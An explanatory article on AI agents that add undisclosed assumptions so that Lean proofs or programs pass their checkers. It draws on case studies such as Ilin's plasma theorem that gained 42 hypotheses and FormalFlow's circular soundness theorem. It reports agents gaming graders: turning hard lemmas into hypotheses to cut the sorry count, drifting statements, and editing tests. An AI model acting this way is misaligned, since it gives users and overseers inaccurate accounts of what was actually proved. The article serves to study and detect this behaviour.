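# AI agents that quietly add assumptions to declare a task solved

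## What an added assumption is and why checkers accept it

An added assumption is a condition that a solution relies on but that the task neither states nor implies. For example, a proof may hold only for even numbers when the request was for all numbers, or a program may work only on sorted lists when the input isn't guaranteed to be sorted. Similarly, a reported attack may need an access right that real attackers lack, and a delivery plan may need a bridge to be open.

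AI agents are language models that work through long tasks by writing code, running tools and reading the results. When an agent adds an assumption and then reports the task as solved, its work is often correct if the added assumption holds. This failure is hard to catch because the usual safeguard is an automatic check of correctness.

Every such task has a specification and a grader. The specification is the written or formal statement of what a solution must achieve. The grader decides whether the task counts as solved, and it can be a proof checker, a test suite, a script, another model or a person. The grader accepts a solution with an added assumption when it checks for something a little weaker than what the user wanted.

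### A theorem with one extra hypothesis

Theorem proving shows the mechanism most plainly, because a formal proof has to spell out everything it uses. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of a formal proof. Suppose a user wants a proof that n² + n is even for every natural number n. In Lean the request might look like this, with `sorry`, Lean's visible placeholder for a missing proof, standing where the proof should go:

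```
theorem requested (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  sorry
```

The agent returns this:

```
theorem returned (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n + n) :=
  (h.mul_left n).add h
```

The second theorem compiles. The added `(h : Even n)` is a hypothesis, a condition in the statement that the proof can use without proving it. The argument is correct, because if n is even then n·n is even, and the sum of two even numbers is even. But the result is conditional ("if P, then Q" where the user asked for Q) and doesn't cover odd numbers.

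To prove the requested theorem, someone has to discharge the hypothesis, which means proving or checking it so that the result no longer depends on it. Nobody can prove that every n is even, but one can treat the odd numbers separately. If n is odd, its square is also odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Once both cases are proved, the theorem no longer needs the hypothesis.

Any reader can spot the `h` in a one-line statement, but real statements are longer. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Hypotheses can also accumulate over a long project, a pattern called hypothesis creep. One theorem in plasma physics gained 42 of them.

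An agent can also put the assumption outside the statement, as an axiom, which a proof system accepts without proof. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official manual warns that after declaring `False` as an axiom, a user can prove 2 = 5 in one more line. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Any use of `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to look for anything beyond three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

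Hypotheses do not appear in that list. Yakov Pechersky demonstrated this in Dean Young's thread *What lean can't do* (2022) on the Lean community's chat server, using a lemma whose hypothesis is 1 = 2 and whose conclusion is 3 = 4. Lean accepted the lemma and reported no axioms. When Pechersky instead "proved" 1 = 2 with `sorry` and built on that, the report listed the `sorry`. A hypothesis is part of what a theorem states, and "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4" is true, so logically there is nothing to flag. But the theorem is useless to a user who asked for a proof of 3 = 4, and a search for `sorry` and stray axioms will not reveal that.

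An agent can also add an assumption by changing a definition. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes agents that write proofs about real-time scheduling in the proof assistant Rocq, says an agent might "cheat" by silently changing the theorem statement, weakening a definition or introducing an unproven axiom, and the file could still compile. *ProsaBuddy* therefore treats neither the agent's declaration of success nor a successful compilation as evidence of a valid proof.

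### Why an extra premise never breaks a proof

One fact of logic lies behind all of this. Write G ⊢ C for "the premises G prove the claim C". Then for any further premise A whatsoever:

if G ⊢ C, then G, A ⊢ C.

Logicians call this property monotonicity, and the corresponding rule weakening. The reason is simple. A proof is a finite list of steps, and each step cites premises or earlier steps. Put one more premise on the shelf and every citation still points to something that is there. Lean users can write the same fact as a one-line program, because in Lean a proof of "if A, then C" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of C:

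```
theorem weaken (A C : Prop) (c : C) : A → C := fun _ => c
```

The function throws its input away and returns the proof of C that it already had.

The converse of this rule does not hold, since G, A ⊢ C does not imply G ⊢ C. Adding premises can therefore enlarge the set of provable claims but never shrink it. For an agent looking for anything the kernel will accept, an extra premise has no downside and may help a great deal. If a grader tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises in the submitted file, an extra premise can never turn a pass into a fail. A grader that also compares the premises with the specification can reject the submission, but that test is harder to build.

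At one extreme, the agent assumes the conclusion itself:

```
theorem circular (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n * n + n)) : Even (n * n + n) := h
```

At the other, the agent assumes something contradictory:

```
theorem empty (n : ℕ) (h : n < n) : Even (n * n + n) :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

This theorem is vacuous, meaning it is true only because its conditions can never all be met. They require a number to be smaller than itself, and any claim follows from a contradiction. The same hypothesis would also prove the false claim that n² + n is odd.

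Both of these contradictions are easy to spot, but one spread over several hypotheses is harder to notice because each hypothesis can look reasonable by itself. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, gives a small example. The informal claim is that every prime above 2 is odd. The Lean theorem in the lecture assumes that p is prime and that p = 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number meets both hypotheses, because 4 is not prime, yet the kernel accepts the theorem. To rule out vacuity, it is enough to find one object that meets every hypothesis. For `returned` above, n = 2 works. For a theorem about solutions of a difficult equation, finding such an object may be a research problem.

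An agent may also use a milder version of the circular assumption, in which it assumes the most difficult lemma instead of the conclusion and then carefully proves the easy remainder. The resulting file is long and contains real proof steps, but most of the problem is assumed in the hypothesis.

Programs obey the same rule. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a logic for reasoning about programs. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple, which computer scientists now usually write as {P} C {Q}, reads: if P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Suppose a user wants a function that finds the position of an item in any list. The agent writes a binary search, which looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. It meets the specification

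{the list is sorted} C {the answer is the item's position},

while the user's version has no condition in the first bracket. Strengthening a precondition never invalidates a triple: if {P} C {Q} holds, so does {P and A} C {Q}. In the limit, {false} C {Q} holds for every program and every postcondition, since no run can begin in a state where "false" is true. A test suite whose examples all happen to be sorted lists will therefore pass the binary search, and nothing in the passing result distinguishes it from a function that works on every list. Actions in a plan have preconditions too. "Unload the truck" requires a truck that has arrived.

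### Which assumptions do harm

Assumptions are not a defect as such. Mathematicians prove theorems on the condition that some famous conjecture holds, engineers design bridges for a stated maximum load, and both kinds of result are useful. Three questions sort the harmless cases from the harmful ones:

1. Does the task license the assumption?
2. Is it true, or can someone prove it?
3. Did the agent disclose it?

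Deciding whether a task licenses an assumption can take judgment. Buzzard's post includes a Lean statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. An agent could repair it by adding the hypothesis that a, b and c are positive. This would not be an added assumption under the definition above, because the actual theorem concerns positive whole numbers, so the task implies the condition even though the formal text omits it. A grader that rejected every departure from the given text would wrongly reject this repair. The agent should still tell the user about it, since the formal statement contained an error.

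Some added conditions restrict the range of the theorem. For example, "n is even" is true of some numbers and false of others, and the restriction matters if it excludes cases the user cares about. Other conditions, such as "this inequality holds for every finite group of a certain kind", are complete claims that are either true or false. If somebody proves such a claim elsewhere, the condition can be dropped and the rest of the work stands unchanged.

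The final proof may not use an added hypothesis at all, because an agent can rewrite the step that needed it and leave the hypothesis in place. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers with Lean and language model agents, uses a script to find which hypotheses the final proof uses. It counts an outside result as a condition only if one of those hypotheses mentions it. An unused hypothesis is easy to delete, but anyone who applies the theorem before then has to supply it.

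Disclosure means telling the user, in the report, which conditions the result depends on. A hypothesis in line 4,000 of a source file is visible in principle, but it is not disclosed if the accompanying message reads "theorem proved". *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, recommends that collaborative platforms include conditional hypotheses in the posted goal, so that nobody posts an unconditional goal for a conditional proposal.

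Disclosing an assumption does not prove it. The lecture on auto-formalization describes a Lean project about elementary functions in which a few corollaries rest on a condition called `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`. The project does not prove that the condition is ever met, so the corollaries are logically sound but may be vacuous. The project labels them that way, so readers know exactly what is missing. Without the label, they would look like finished theorems.

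An unauthorized assumption does the most harm when it is both false and undisclosed, because the user may be left with a theorem that applies to nothing. A true but undisclosed assumption does less damage, because someone can prove it later. The user still underestimates how much work remains, which can be nearly all of the proof.

### The unit distance counterexample, with and without a condition

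An episode from spring 2026 shows a proper use of a conditional result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie at distance exactly 1, and conjectured an upper bound of n^(1 + C/log log n), which grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample, showing that for some fixed δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, so the result did not depend on a formal proof. Whether a computer could verify it was a separate question.

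The first answer came within a week. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (July 2026), Buzzard recounts an email of 26 May from Michael Freedman, chief science officer of the company Logical Intelligence, whose system had translated the paper into Lean. Buzzard and a colleague, Thomas Browning, looked at the code and found a formal proof that if a certain profound theorem about numbers is true, then Erdős's conjecture fails. Proving that theorem takes more than a hundred pages and needs large parts of class field theory, which Lean's mathematical library did not yet cover in enough depth.

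Buzzard credits the profound theorem to Golod and Shafarevich. The company's own announcement, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), lists two textbook results as conditions, down from about 30 at the start of the work. Both concern the number of generators d and the number of relations r that it takes to describe a group:

- The Golod–Shafarevich inequality: every nontrivial finite p-group (a group whose size is a power of the prime p) satisfies d² < 4r.
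- Shafarevich's bound: for a number field F and an odd prime p, a certain Galois group G attached to F satisfies r ≤ d + r₁ + r₂ − 1 + δ_p, where r₁ and r₂ count the real and complex places of F, and δ_p is 1 or 0 according to whether F contains a primitive p-th root of unity.

The counterexample needs an infinite tower of number fields, which the two results together provide. Suppose p = 3 and F is a field of degree 3 whose three embeddings are all real. Then r₁ = 3, r₂ = 0 and δ₃ = 0, so Shafarevich's bound gives r ≤ d + 2. If G were finite, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality would give d² < 4(d + 2). This fails once d reaches 6, since 36 is not less than 32. So a field of this kind with d ≥ 6 has an infinite G, and therefore an infinite tower. The actual proof uses similar reasoning, but it imposes extra relations on G and therefore needs more generators. A machine can easily check the arithmetic,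 but the two inequalities are deep results, and the first formalization assumed them without proof.

Mathematicians doubted neither condition, and the announcement states both in full, with textbook references, in an appendix. It could have put them higher up, because its opening paragraphs say the company "formally verified the result in Lean 4" and the conditions appear only further down. Still, a reader who finishes the page knows what the proof depends on.

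Even a well-known theorem can be misstated when it is written in Lean as a hypothesis. After the first round of work, Buzzard found errors in the system's statements of the outside theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round. Even omitting the word "nontrivial" from the Golod–Shafarevich inequality would make it false, since the trivial group has d = 0 and r = 0, and 0 < 0 does not hold. Everything built on it would then be vacuous, but the kernel would still accept it. Lean cannot compare a hypothesis with a textbook, so Logical Intelligence asked professional mathematicians to do it.

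Meanwhile, Kim Morrison had posed the disproof as a formal challenge in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. The statement requires a δ > 0 and suitable sets of points. It contains no hypothesis about number fields, so a proof that depends on one does not meet the challenge. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Alexeev had steered a new OpenAI model called Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. The proof is public in the repository *Erdos90*. Buzzard ran the code and found that it contained proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory.

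The conditional version was 33,087 lines long. The version that also proved the two conditions was about 36 times as long, though the comparison is rough because different systems wrote the two proofs. An agent that had quietly assumed both inequalities and reported the conjecture as formally disproved would have skipped most of the work, and every step in its file could still have been valid.

### Failures that look similar

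An agent can also get credit for unfinished work by tampering with the grader, for instance by editing the tests or overwriting the file that holds the score. Like adding an assumption, this is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for training or testing without doing the intended task. But when an agent tampers with the grader, the score reflects the interference, and the submitted work may be wrong under every condition. When an agent adds an assumption, the grader runs as designed and its verdict is accurate about what it tested.

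A fault in the checker is another, separate problem, because a kernel with no bugs would still accept the theorem `returned`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that in July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement.

Ordinary mistakes differ from added assumptions. Buzzard's November post mentions that a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before. No reasonable condition would make a wrong sign correct. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since one can recast almost any error as an assumption ("suppose that this step is valid"). A practical test is to write the suspect step as an explicit condition, then ask whether the rest follows and whether the condition could hold in the cases the user cares about. If both are true, the conditional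 result is worth keeping.

The word "quietly" describes the agent's report to the user, not its motive. An agent may omit a condition because the condition entered hundreds of steps earlier and dropped out of a summary, because it resembles the background conditions that textbooks leave unstated, or because training rewarded work that looked finished. The omission looks the same to the user in each case. Some sources use words that suggest intent. The Lean Language Reference files unreviewed AI-generated proofs under "malicious", next to code written to trick the user, but this is advice about how strictly to check them. Logical Intelligence goes further, writing that language models sometimes "intentionally try to fool checkers". A proof file can show that a hypothesis is present and that the proof uses it, but not why the agent added it.

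## A plasma physics theorem that gained 42 hypotheses

In the first ten days of March 2026, the mathematician Vasily Ilin had AI agents write a Lean proof of a theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles. The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations describe how the particles spread over positions and velocities while they collide and push on one another through electric and magnetic fields. The theorem covers a plasma in a smooth steady state, in a box whose opposite faces are joined (a 3-torus). According to the theorem, if few enough of the particles are very fast, then their velocities follow the same bell curve, called a Maxwellian, everywhere in the box, the electric field is zero, and the magnetic field is constant.

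Ilin wrote none of the code. According to the project's public repository, *Clawristotle* (Ilin, 2026), Google's reasoning model Gemini DeepThink produced the informal proof, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote nearly all of the Lean, and Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, worked on individual lemmas. Ilin sent Claude Code 229 prompts, which led to more than 27,000 agent turns, and spent about 50 hours supervising. The finished proof has 10,445 lines. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin's paper on the project, reports a subscription cost of $325.

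### How the hypotheses piled up

The main problem was what the paper calls hypothesis creep. The theorem depended on a chain of lemmas, with a `sorry` in place of each missing proof. When Claude Code found a lemma hard to prove, by default it added the lemma's statement to the main theorem as a hypothesis instead, and Lean compiled the result. By 4 March the main theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which should have been proved as lemmas.

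A made-up miniature shows the move. Suppose the goal is that the product of three consecutive numbers is always divisible by 6. The agent has already proved a lemma `two`, that 2 divides the product. It still needs the same for 3:

```
lemma three (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem six (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two n
  have h3 := three n
  omega
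```

The last line calls a Lean procedure for simple arithmetic, which combines the two facts. The file has one `sorry`, and anyone can see what is missing. Now the agent gives up on `three` and moves it:

```
theorem six (n : ℕ) (h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) :
    6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two n
  omega
```

The count of `sorry`s has dropped from one to zero, but the agent has done no mathematics. The amount of unfinished work is the number of `sorry`s plus the number of hypotheses that should be lemmas. Moving a lemma into the hypotheses lowers the first number by one and raises the second by one, so the total doesn't change, even though it looks like progress to anyone who tracks only the `sorry`s.

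In this example the repair is easy, because one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. The plasma proof had dozens of corresponding lemmas, and proving one could take hundreds of lines of analysis.

Ilin plotted the number of `sorry`s over the life of the project. It fell from 25 on 2 March to 7 the next day. The drop was real, and Ilin credits Aristotle with it, but hypotheses were accumulating in the same days and the plot doesn't show them. The count first reached zero on 7 March, when the agents had proved only an abstract version of the theorem, for any setting with a certain list of properties. On 8 March they began to show that real electrical collisions have those properties, and 35 new `sorry`s appeared. They cleared those within about a day.

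Other groups have run into the same problem with the count. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) rejects it as a measure of quality. In that project, a faithful statement that still contains a `sorry` counts as progress, and the team must revert a proved statement that no longer matches the source. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports a problem similar to hypothesis creep, in which an agent keeps announcing that it has "reduced the problem" to another lemma but never reaches the hard part. The paper separately discusses agents that formalize something other than the intended theorem, and its remedy is to fix a set of approved Lean statements before work begins. Fixed statements would have blocked Ilin's 42 hypotheses, but they require someone to know the right statement in advance, and Ilin's agents finished the formal proof before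 the ordinary mathematics paper reached its final draft.

### Getting from 42 to 12

Ilin first tried correcting the agent in conversation. On 3 March, after several earlier reminders, Ilin wrote to it that if it needed a mathematical fact, "it should be a lemma with a sorry, not a hypothesis". A day later the theorem had gained 42 hypotheses. The rule then went into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of a session, and Ilin still displays it in the repository: "The goal is not to end up with 0 sorry's!" Moving the rule there may have mattered because Claude Code filled its working memory and had to compress it 164 times during the project, and a complaint made in conversation can get lost in a summary.

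Under this rule, the agent leaves more visible gaps, but they stay on the list of things to prove because each is a lemma with a `sorry`. An unproved statement added as a hypothesis drops off that list.

With the rule in place, the agents worked through the 42 hypotheses. Some turned out to follow from others. For example, one hypothesis was that the particle density ρ(x) = ∫ f(x, v) dv is continuous, where f(x, v) is the density of particles at position x with velocity v. If f is continuous and always lies below some function g(v) with a finite integral, a standard theorem implies that ρ is continuous, so the agents proved it instead of assuming it.

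Some of the reduction, though, came from bundling conditions together. Fifteen conditions on how fast f decays at high velocities went into a single bundle called `VelocityDecayConditions`, which makes the theorem much easier to read but doesn't prove any of them. If the bundle counts as one hypothesis, bundling accounts for up to 14 of the 30 hypotheses that disappeared between 42 and 12. A count of hypotheses is a better measure than a count of `sorry`s, though an agent could game it in much the same way.

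As a different sort of check, the agents sent 220 lemmas to Aristotle. It proved 111, disproved 28, and returned 66 with gaps remaining. The other 15 runs failed or never started. Ilin's paper describes the disproofs as arguably more valuable than the proofs. Some of the disproved lemmas failed on Vitali sets, which are sets of real numbers so irregular that no sensible notion of length applies to them. Others were decay estimates that are wrong for the Coulomb force, the force between electric charges.

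The `sorry` rule helps expose false assumptions. Suppose the agent in the miniature had wanted the false lemma that 4 always divides n(n + 1)(n + 2). With n = 1, the product is 6. If the agent states the lemma with a `sorry`, it goes to Aristotle, which can find the counterexample. But nobody tries to prove the claim if the agent makes it a hypothesis of the main theorem. If that hypothesis says that 4 divides the product for every n, the theorem is vacuous.

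Several disproofs also showed that a lemma had too few conditions. The agents had left out measurability, a mild regularity condition without which an integral may be undefined, and the correct fix was to add it. Banning all new hypotheses would therefore have been a mistake.

The agents also reviewed their own work. Claude Code ran in a loop, often overnight, and each of the 122 cycles included a `/critique` step, an instruction to attack the code and look for gaps, dead code and weak definitions. By Ilin's account, it caught unused imports, stale comments and descriptions that no longer matched the code. These are mostly housekeeping problems, though the mismatched descriptions matter because a reader may trust them and skip the code. On some automated runs, the agent finished a cycle without changing anything of substance while its own list of criticisms still had open items, and Ilin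 had to rewrite the prompts.

### A hypothesis that had to stay

One of the conditions the theorem still needs is a polynomial bound on the score, which is the gradient of log f with respect to velocity, or ∇f / f. The score's magnitude must be at most C(1 + |v|)^k for some constants C and k.

The proof needs this when it multiplies the collision term by log f and integrates over all velocities. After an integration by parts, the result can only have one sign. In a steady state it must be zero, so the velocities must follow a bell curve. This argument requires the integrals to be finite and the boundary terms at infinite velocity to vanish. If f shrinks faster than any power of |v| and the score grows no faster than some power, the products in the integrals shrink fast enough to ensure both.

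Could an agent have derived the bound from the decay of f? No, because the decay conditions limit how large f can be, while the score has f in the denominator. Take

f(v) = exp(−e^{|v|²}).

This function is smooth and positive, and it decays faster than any bell curve. Its score is −2v·e^{|v|²}, which grows faster than any polynomial, so a lemma deriving the bound from decay alone would be false.

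A Maxwellian satisfies the bound, since its score is a linear function of v. But the theorem is meant to prove that f is a Maxwellian, so assuming it here would be circular. Someone may eventually derive the bound from the steady-state equations, which would make the theorem stronger. Until then, the bound restricts which plasmas the theorem covers, and it belongs in the theorem's statement, where a physicist can object to it.

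### Can all twelve hold at once?

Twelve reasonable conditions can still contradict one another, which would make the theorem vacuous. To rule this out, the agents formally proved a non-vacuousness theorem, which shows that at least one object, the equilibrium Maxwellian, satisfies every hypothesis. Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, suggested this after Ilin announced the result on the Lean community's chat server.

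The non-vacuousness theorem is an easy and valuable check, but it can rule out only contradictory hypotheses and not circular ones. The main theorem concludes that f must be a Maxwellian. If an agent had added the hypothesis "f is a Maxwellian", the Maxwellian used as the example would have satisfied that too, and the check would still have passed. A different example wouldn't help, because if the main theorem is true, every object that meets its conditions is a Maxwellian. The same limit applies to any theorem proving that only one kind of solution exists. Somebody has to read the hypotheses to catch circular ones, and Ilin did, judging whether each of the twelve made physical sense.

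### The condition that meant "analytic"

Gouëzel also found an error. The theorem required f to satisfy `ContDiff ℝ ⊤`. Ilin intended this to mean "smooth" (having derivatives of every order), but in Mathlib it means something stricter.

`ContDiff` takes a number that sets how many continuous derivatives a function must have, and `⊤`, read "top", is the largest value allowed. Until late 2024 the scale ran 0, 1, 2 and so on up to ∞, so `⊤` meant smooth. Gouëzel himself changed this by adding a step above ∞, called ω, for analytic functions, which he had proposed in the thread *Integrate analytic functions in the smooth hierarchy* (2024). *Higher Order Differential Calculus in Mathlib* (Gouëzel, 2025) explains that geometry over some unusual number systems works well only with analytic functions, and that a single scale saves the library from proving everything twice. After the change, `⊤`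 meant ω. Some older code stopped compiling, which alerted its owners, but a line containing `⊤` could also keep compiling with a new meaning.

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals the sum of a power series. Every analytic function is smooth, but some smooth functions are not analytic. The standard example is the function that equals e^(−1/x) for x > 0 and 0 for x ≤ 0. All its derivatives at 0 are 0, so its power series there sums to 0, but the function is positive for every x > 0. A theorem about analytic steady states leaves out every steady state that is smooth but not analytic, and nobody had asked for that restriction.

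The fix was quick. The theorem now requires three continuous derivatives in velocity and two in space. It assumes less than the version Ilin announced, so it is stronger. The proof had never needed analyticity, which distinguishes this error from hypothesis creep, where the agent adds a condition to skip a hard step. Here the condition came from a symbol whose meaning had changed, perhaps because the model had learned from code written before the change.

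None of the remedies was suited to catching the error. There was no `sorry` to count. Aristotle's disproofs expose false lemmas, but strengthening a true lemma's hypothesis leaves it true. The Maxwellian is analytic, so it passes the non-vacuousness check under either reading. Claude Code's self-review missed the error for ten days, and so did Ilin, who had read the key definitions. Gouëzel pointed out that it was in "the only line I've checked" and wondered how many more there were. Ilin's paper acknowledges that a similar mismatch could remain in the definitions of the curl and the collision operator until an expert audits them.

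A second project in the same area had a worse version of this problem. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) directed an AI system through a month-long proof about a related equation. The proof's definition of a solution requires an identity to hold for every "test function" in a certain class. At one point that class had become so small that a key statement was vacuously true, yet the project still compiled. Miller credits a human reader with catching the error. The symbol `⊤`, which requires the test functions to be analytic, would be enough to cause it. Test functions are normally zero outside a bounded region, and the only analytic function with that property is zero everywhere, so the identity holds trivially.

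Miller counts a formalization as won when it compiles, contains no `sorry` and rests only on Lean's basic axioms. A theorem with 42 extra hypotheses can meet all three conditions. Miller acknowledges this limit and leaves the mathematician to judge whether the statement is the intended one.

### Why the agent did it, and how far one case goes

Ilin's paper describes related habits, such as marking a goal `sorry` without trying to prove it, or raising Lean's time limit when a proof should have been simpler. It explains them as "rational strategies for an agent optimizing for compilation success rather than proof quality". Hypothesis creep also fits that description, since each extra hypothesis saves the agent from having to prove a lemma.

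The explanation is plausible but untested, because Ilin never ran the same task with a different measure of success. The informal proof may also have contributed. Mathematicians often write "for sufficiently nice f" without spelling out what "nice" means, but Lean requires the exact conditions. An agent that turned each such phrase into a hypothesis would produce a long list even if it weren't trying to reduce the `sorry` count.

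This case also calls for caution because it involves one theorem, one supervisor and one set of tools from March. By November, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude had completed the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with about fourteen million lines of Lean, more than a thousand times the length of Ilin's proof. Newer agents may be less prone to adding hypotheses. But the evidence for this case is unusually good, because Ilin published all 229 prompts and 213 saved versions of the code, so anyone can see when hypotheses were added and removed.

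The choice of theorem probably mattered as well. The plasma theorem legitimately needs a dozen technical conditions about decay and smoothness, so a thirteenth of the same sort is easy to miss. A stray condition would stand out in Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Ilin's next project, a textbook theorem of Grothendieck's with a one-sentence statement, where a stray condition would also stand out.

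## Assumed steps in a long proof about quantum computing

Ilin's agents added their missing lemmas as hypotheses to one theorem, so a reader could see all 42 hypotheses in one place. When many agents share a proof, an assumption can sit several files away from the theorem it weakens. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which this happened repeatedly. The team's system, FormalFlow, coordinates AI agents under human supervision. In 63 days, the agents completed a Lean proof of a theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a landmark result in quantum computing. They wrote all 126,367 lines of the library. The team published the project's full history, so readers can date most of the shortcuts and see what exposed them.

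### The theorem

MIP\* = RE concerns a referee with modest computing power who questions two provers. The provers have unlimited computing power and may share entangled quantum particles, but they cannot talk to each other. According to the result, the referee can use the provers to verify a "yes" answer to any question for which a computer program could confirm that answer by running long enough, such as whether another program ever stops.

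One part of the proof gives the referee a way to check that the provers' answers come from a single polynomial g. It has m variables, each ranging over a finite field of q elements, and degree at most d in each variable. The full table of its values is too long to read, so the referee spot-checks it. The low individual-degree test picks one of three checks at random:

- One prover describes g along a line parallel to an axis, the other gives its value at a point on that line, and the referee compares the two.
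- Both provers give the value of g at the same point.
- The provers repeat the line check with a line that may run diagonally.

Honest provers who have agreed on g always pass. *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves that even two provers who use entanglement to coordinate can pass with high probability only if they behave almost as if each had first measured the quantum state to obtain a whole polynomial and then evaluated it at the referee's point. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues wrote this proof because the original proof of MIP\* = RE relied on an earlier test whose analysis had a gap.

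The proof is an induction on the number of variables. To get from m variables to m + 1, it cuts the larger space into slices, applies the m-variable result to each slice, improves the resulting measurements, and pastes them together. Each stage uses the exact objects and error bounds from the stage before it.

### How an assumption travels

The human supervisors and agents first organized the paper's claims in a blueprint, a map that links each claim to its Lean counterpart and lists what it depends on. Task agents then wrote the Lean proofs, review agents compared proposed changes with the paper, and an orchestrating agent scheduled the work. The supervisors set objectives, resolved discrepancies between the Lean code and the paper, and audited the final definitions. Each agent worked on a small part of the code and started each new session with no record of earlier conversations except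 what was in the shared files.

Dividing a proof like this requires conditional lemmas. If a theorem depends on A and B, one agent can prove "if A and B, then the theorem" while two others prove A and B. *Turing Agent* (2026), another system for Lean proofs, accepts a split only after Lean has verified that the smaller statements together imply the larger one. The smaller statements then become tasks. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) prompts agents to write every earlier lemma they depend on into the current one as a named hypothesis. These assumptions are harmless as long as some agent is assigned to prove them.

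In FormalFlow's early weeks, an agent assigned to prove a statement would sometimes assume it instead. Suppose a lemma is meant to construct a measurement with certain properties, and the agent adds the hypothesis that such a measurement exists. The lemma compiles, which at that stage was enough to count the task as finished. The next agent to use the lemma then has to construct the measurement itself or add the same hypothesis to its own lemma. Adding the hypothesis is easier and also compiles, but it leaves the construction to a later agent.

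By 12 April the main theorem itself had this form. Simplified, it read:

```
structure Package (s : Strategy) : Prop where
  witness : ∃ G_A G_B, Agree s G_A G_B

theorem soundness (s : Strategy) (passes : PassesTest s)
    (package : Package s) : ∃ G_A G_B, Agree s G_A G_B :=
  package.witness
```

The theorem should show that if the provers pass the test, there are two polynomial measurements, `G_A` and `G_B`, that agree with their answers. But the package already contains those measurements, and the proof just takes them out without ever using `passes`, so the theorem is circular.

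Lu and colleagues call this kind of change "statement drift", meaning that a formal statement or definition changes during the work in a way that leaves the intended claim unproved. The change can be an added assumption, a weakened conclusion or an altered definition.

Drift takes more work to correct the longer it lasts. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes an earlier Lean project in which agents proved a theorem about tensors that represent chains of quantum particles. In the first round, the agents assumed two normalization conditions. Physicists can impose either one, but not both for a typical tensor. The resulting theorem was correct only for a much smaller class of tensors, and many later lemmas relied on the extra condition, so removing it meant reorganizing much of the argument. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac rank such early hypotheses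 as the errors that took the most work to correct.

### One `sorry` and 114 unfinished claims

On 29 April, 114 of the 283 target declarations in FormalFlow's blueprint were not yet fully formalized. Of these, 40 had a Lean statement but still lacked a settled proof or dependency, and the other 74 weren't ready to be stated in Lean. Yet the library contained only one `sorry`, at the main theorem, so the work looked nearly done when judged by the number of `sorry`s, the measure that had already misled observers of Ilin's project.

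The `sorry` count stayed at one for 335 commits (saved changes to the code). Meanwhile, the blueprint grew as missing lemmas were discovered, and by 8 May it listed 672 targets, 292 of them unfinished. The unfinished share had risen from 40% to 43%.

That day the project rejected a change that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. Over the next two days, one of the 2020 paper's authors compared nine Lean statements with the published ones and opened an issue for each discrepancy. From 11 May, standing instructions required agents to restore the paper's statements even if that meant putting back a `sorry`. Agents could keep a conditional lemma as an internal helper, but they could no longer present it as the paper's theorem.

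The `sorry` count rose from one to a peak of ten as agents restored the statements, then fell to zero on 23 May, but 23 blueprint targets remained unfinished for a few more hours.

### Projectors on an unrelated space

A quantum measurement assigns a matrix A_a to each possible answer a. The measurement is projective if every matrix is a projector, meaning that it equals both its square and its conjugate transpose. The paper's rounding lemma turns an almost projective measurement into exact projectors R_a close to the original A_a, much as one might round 0.98 to 1.

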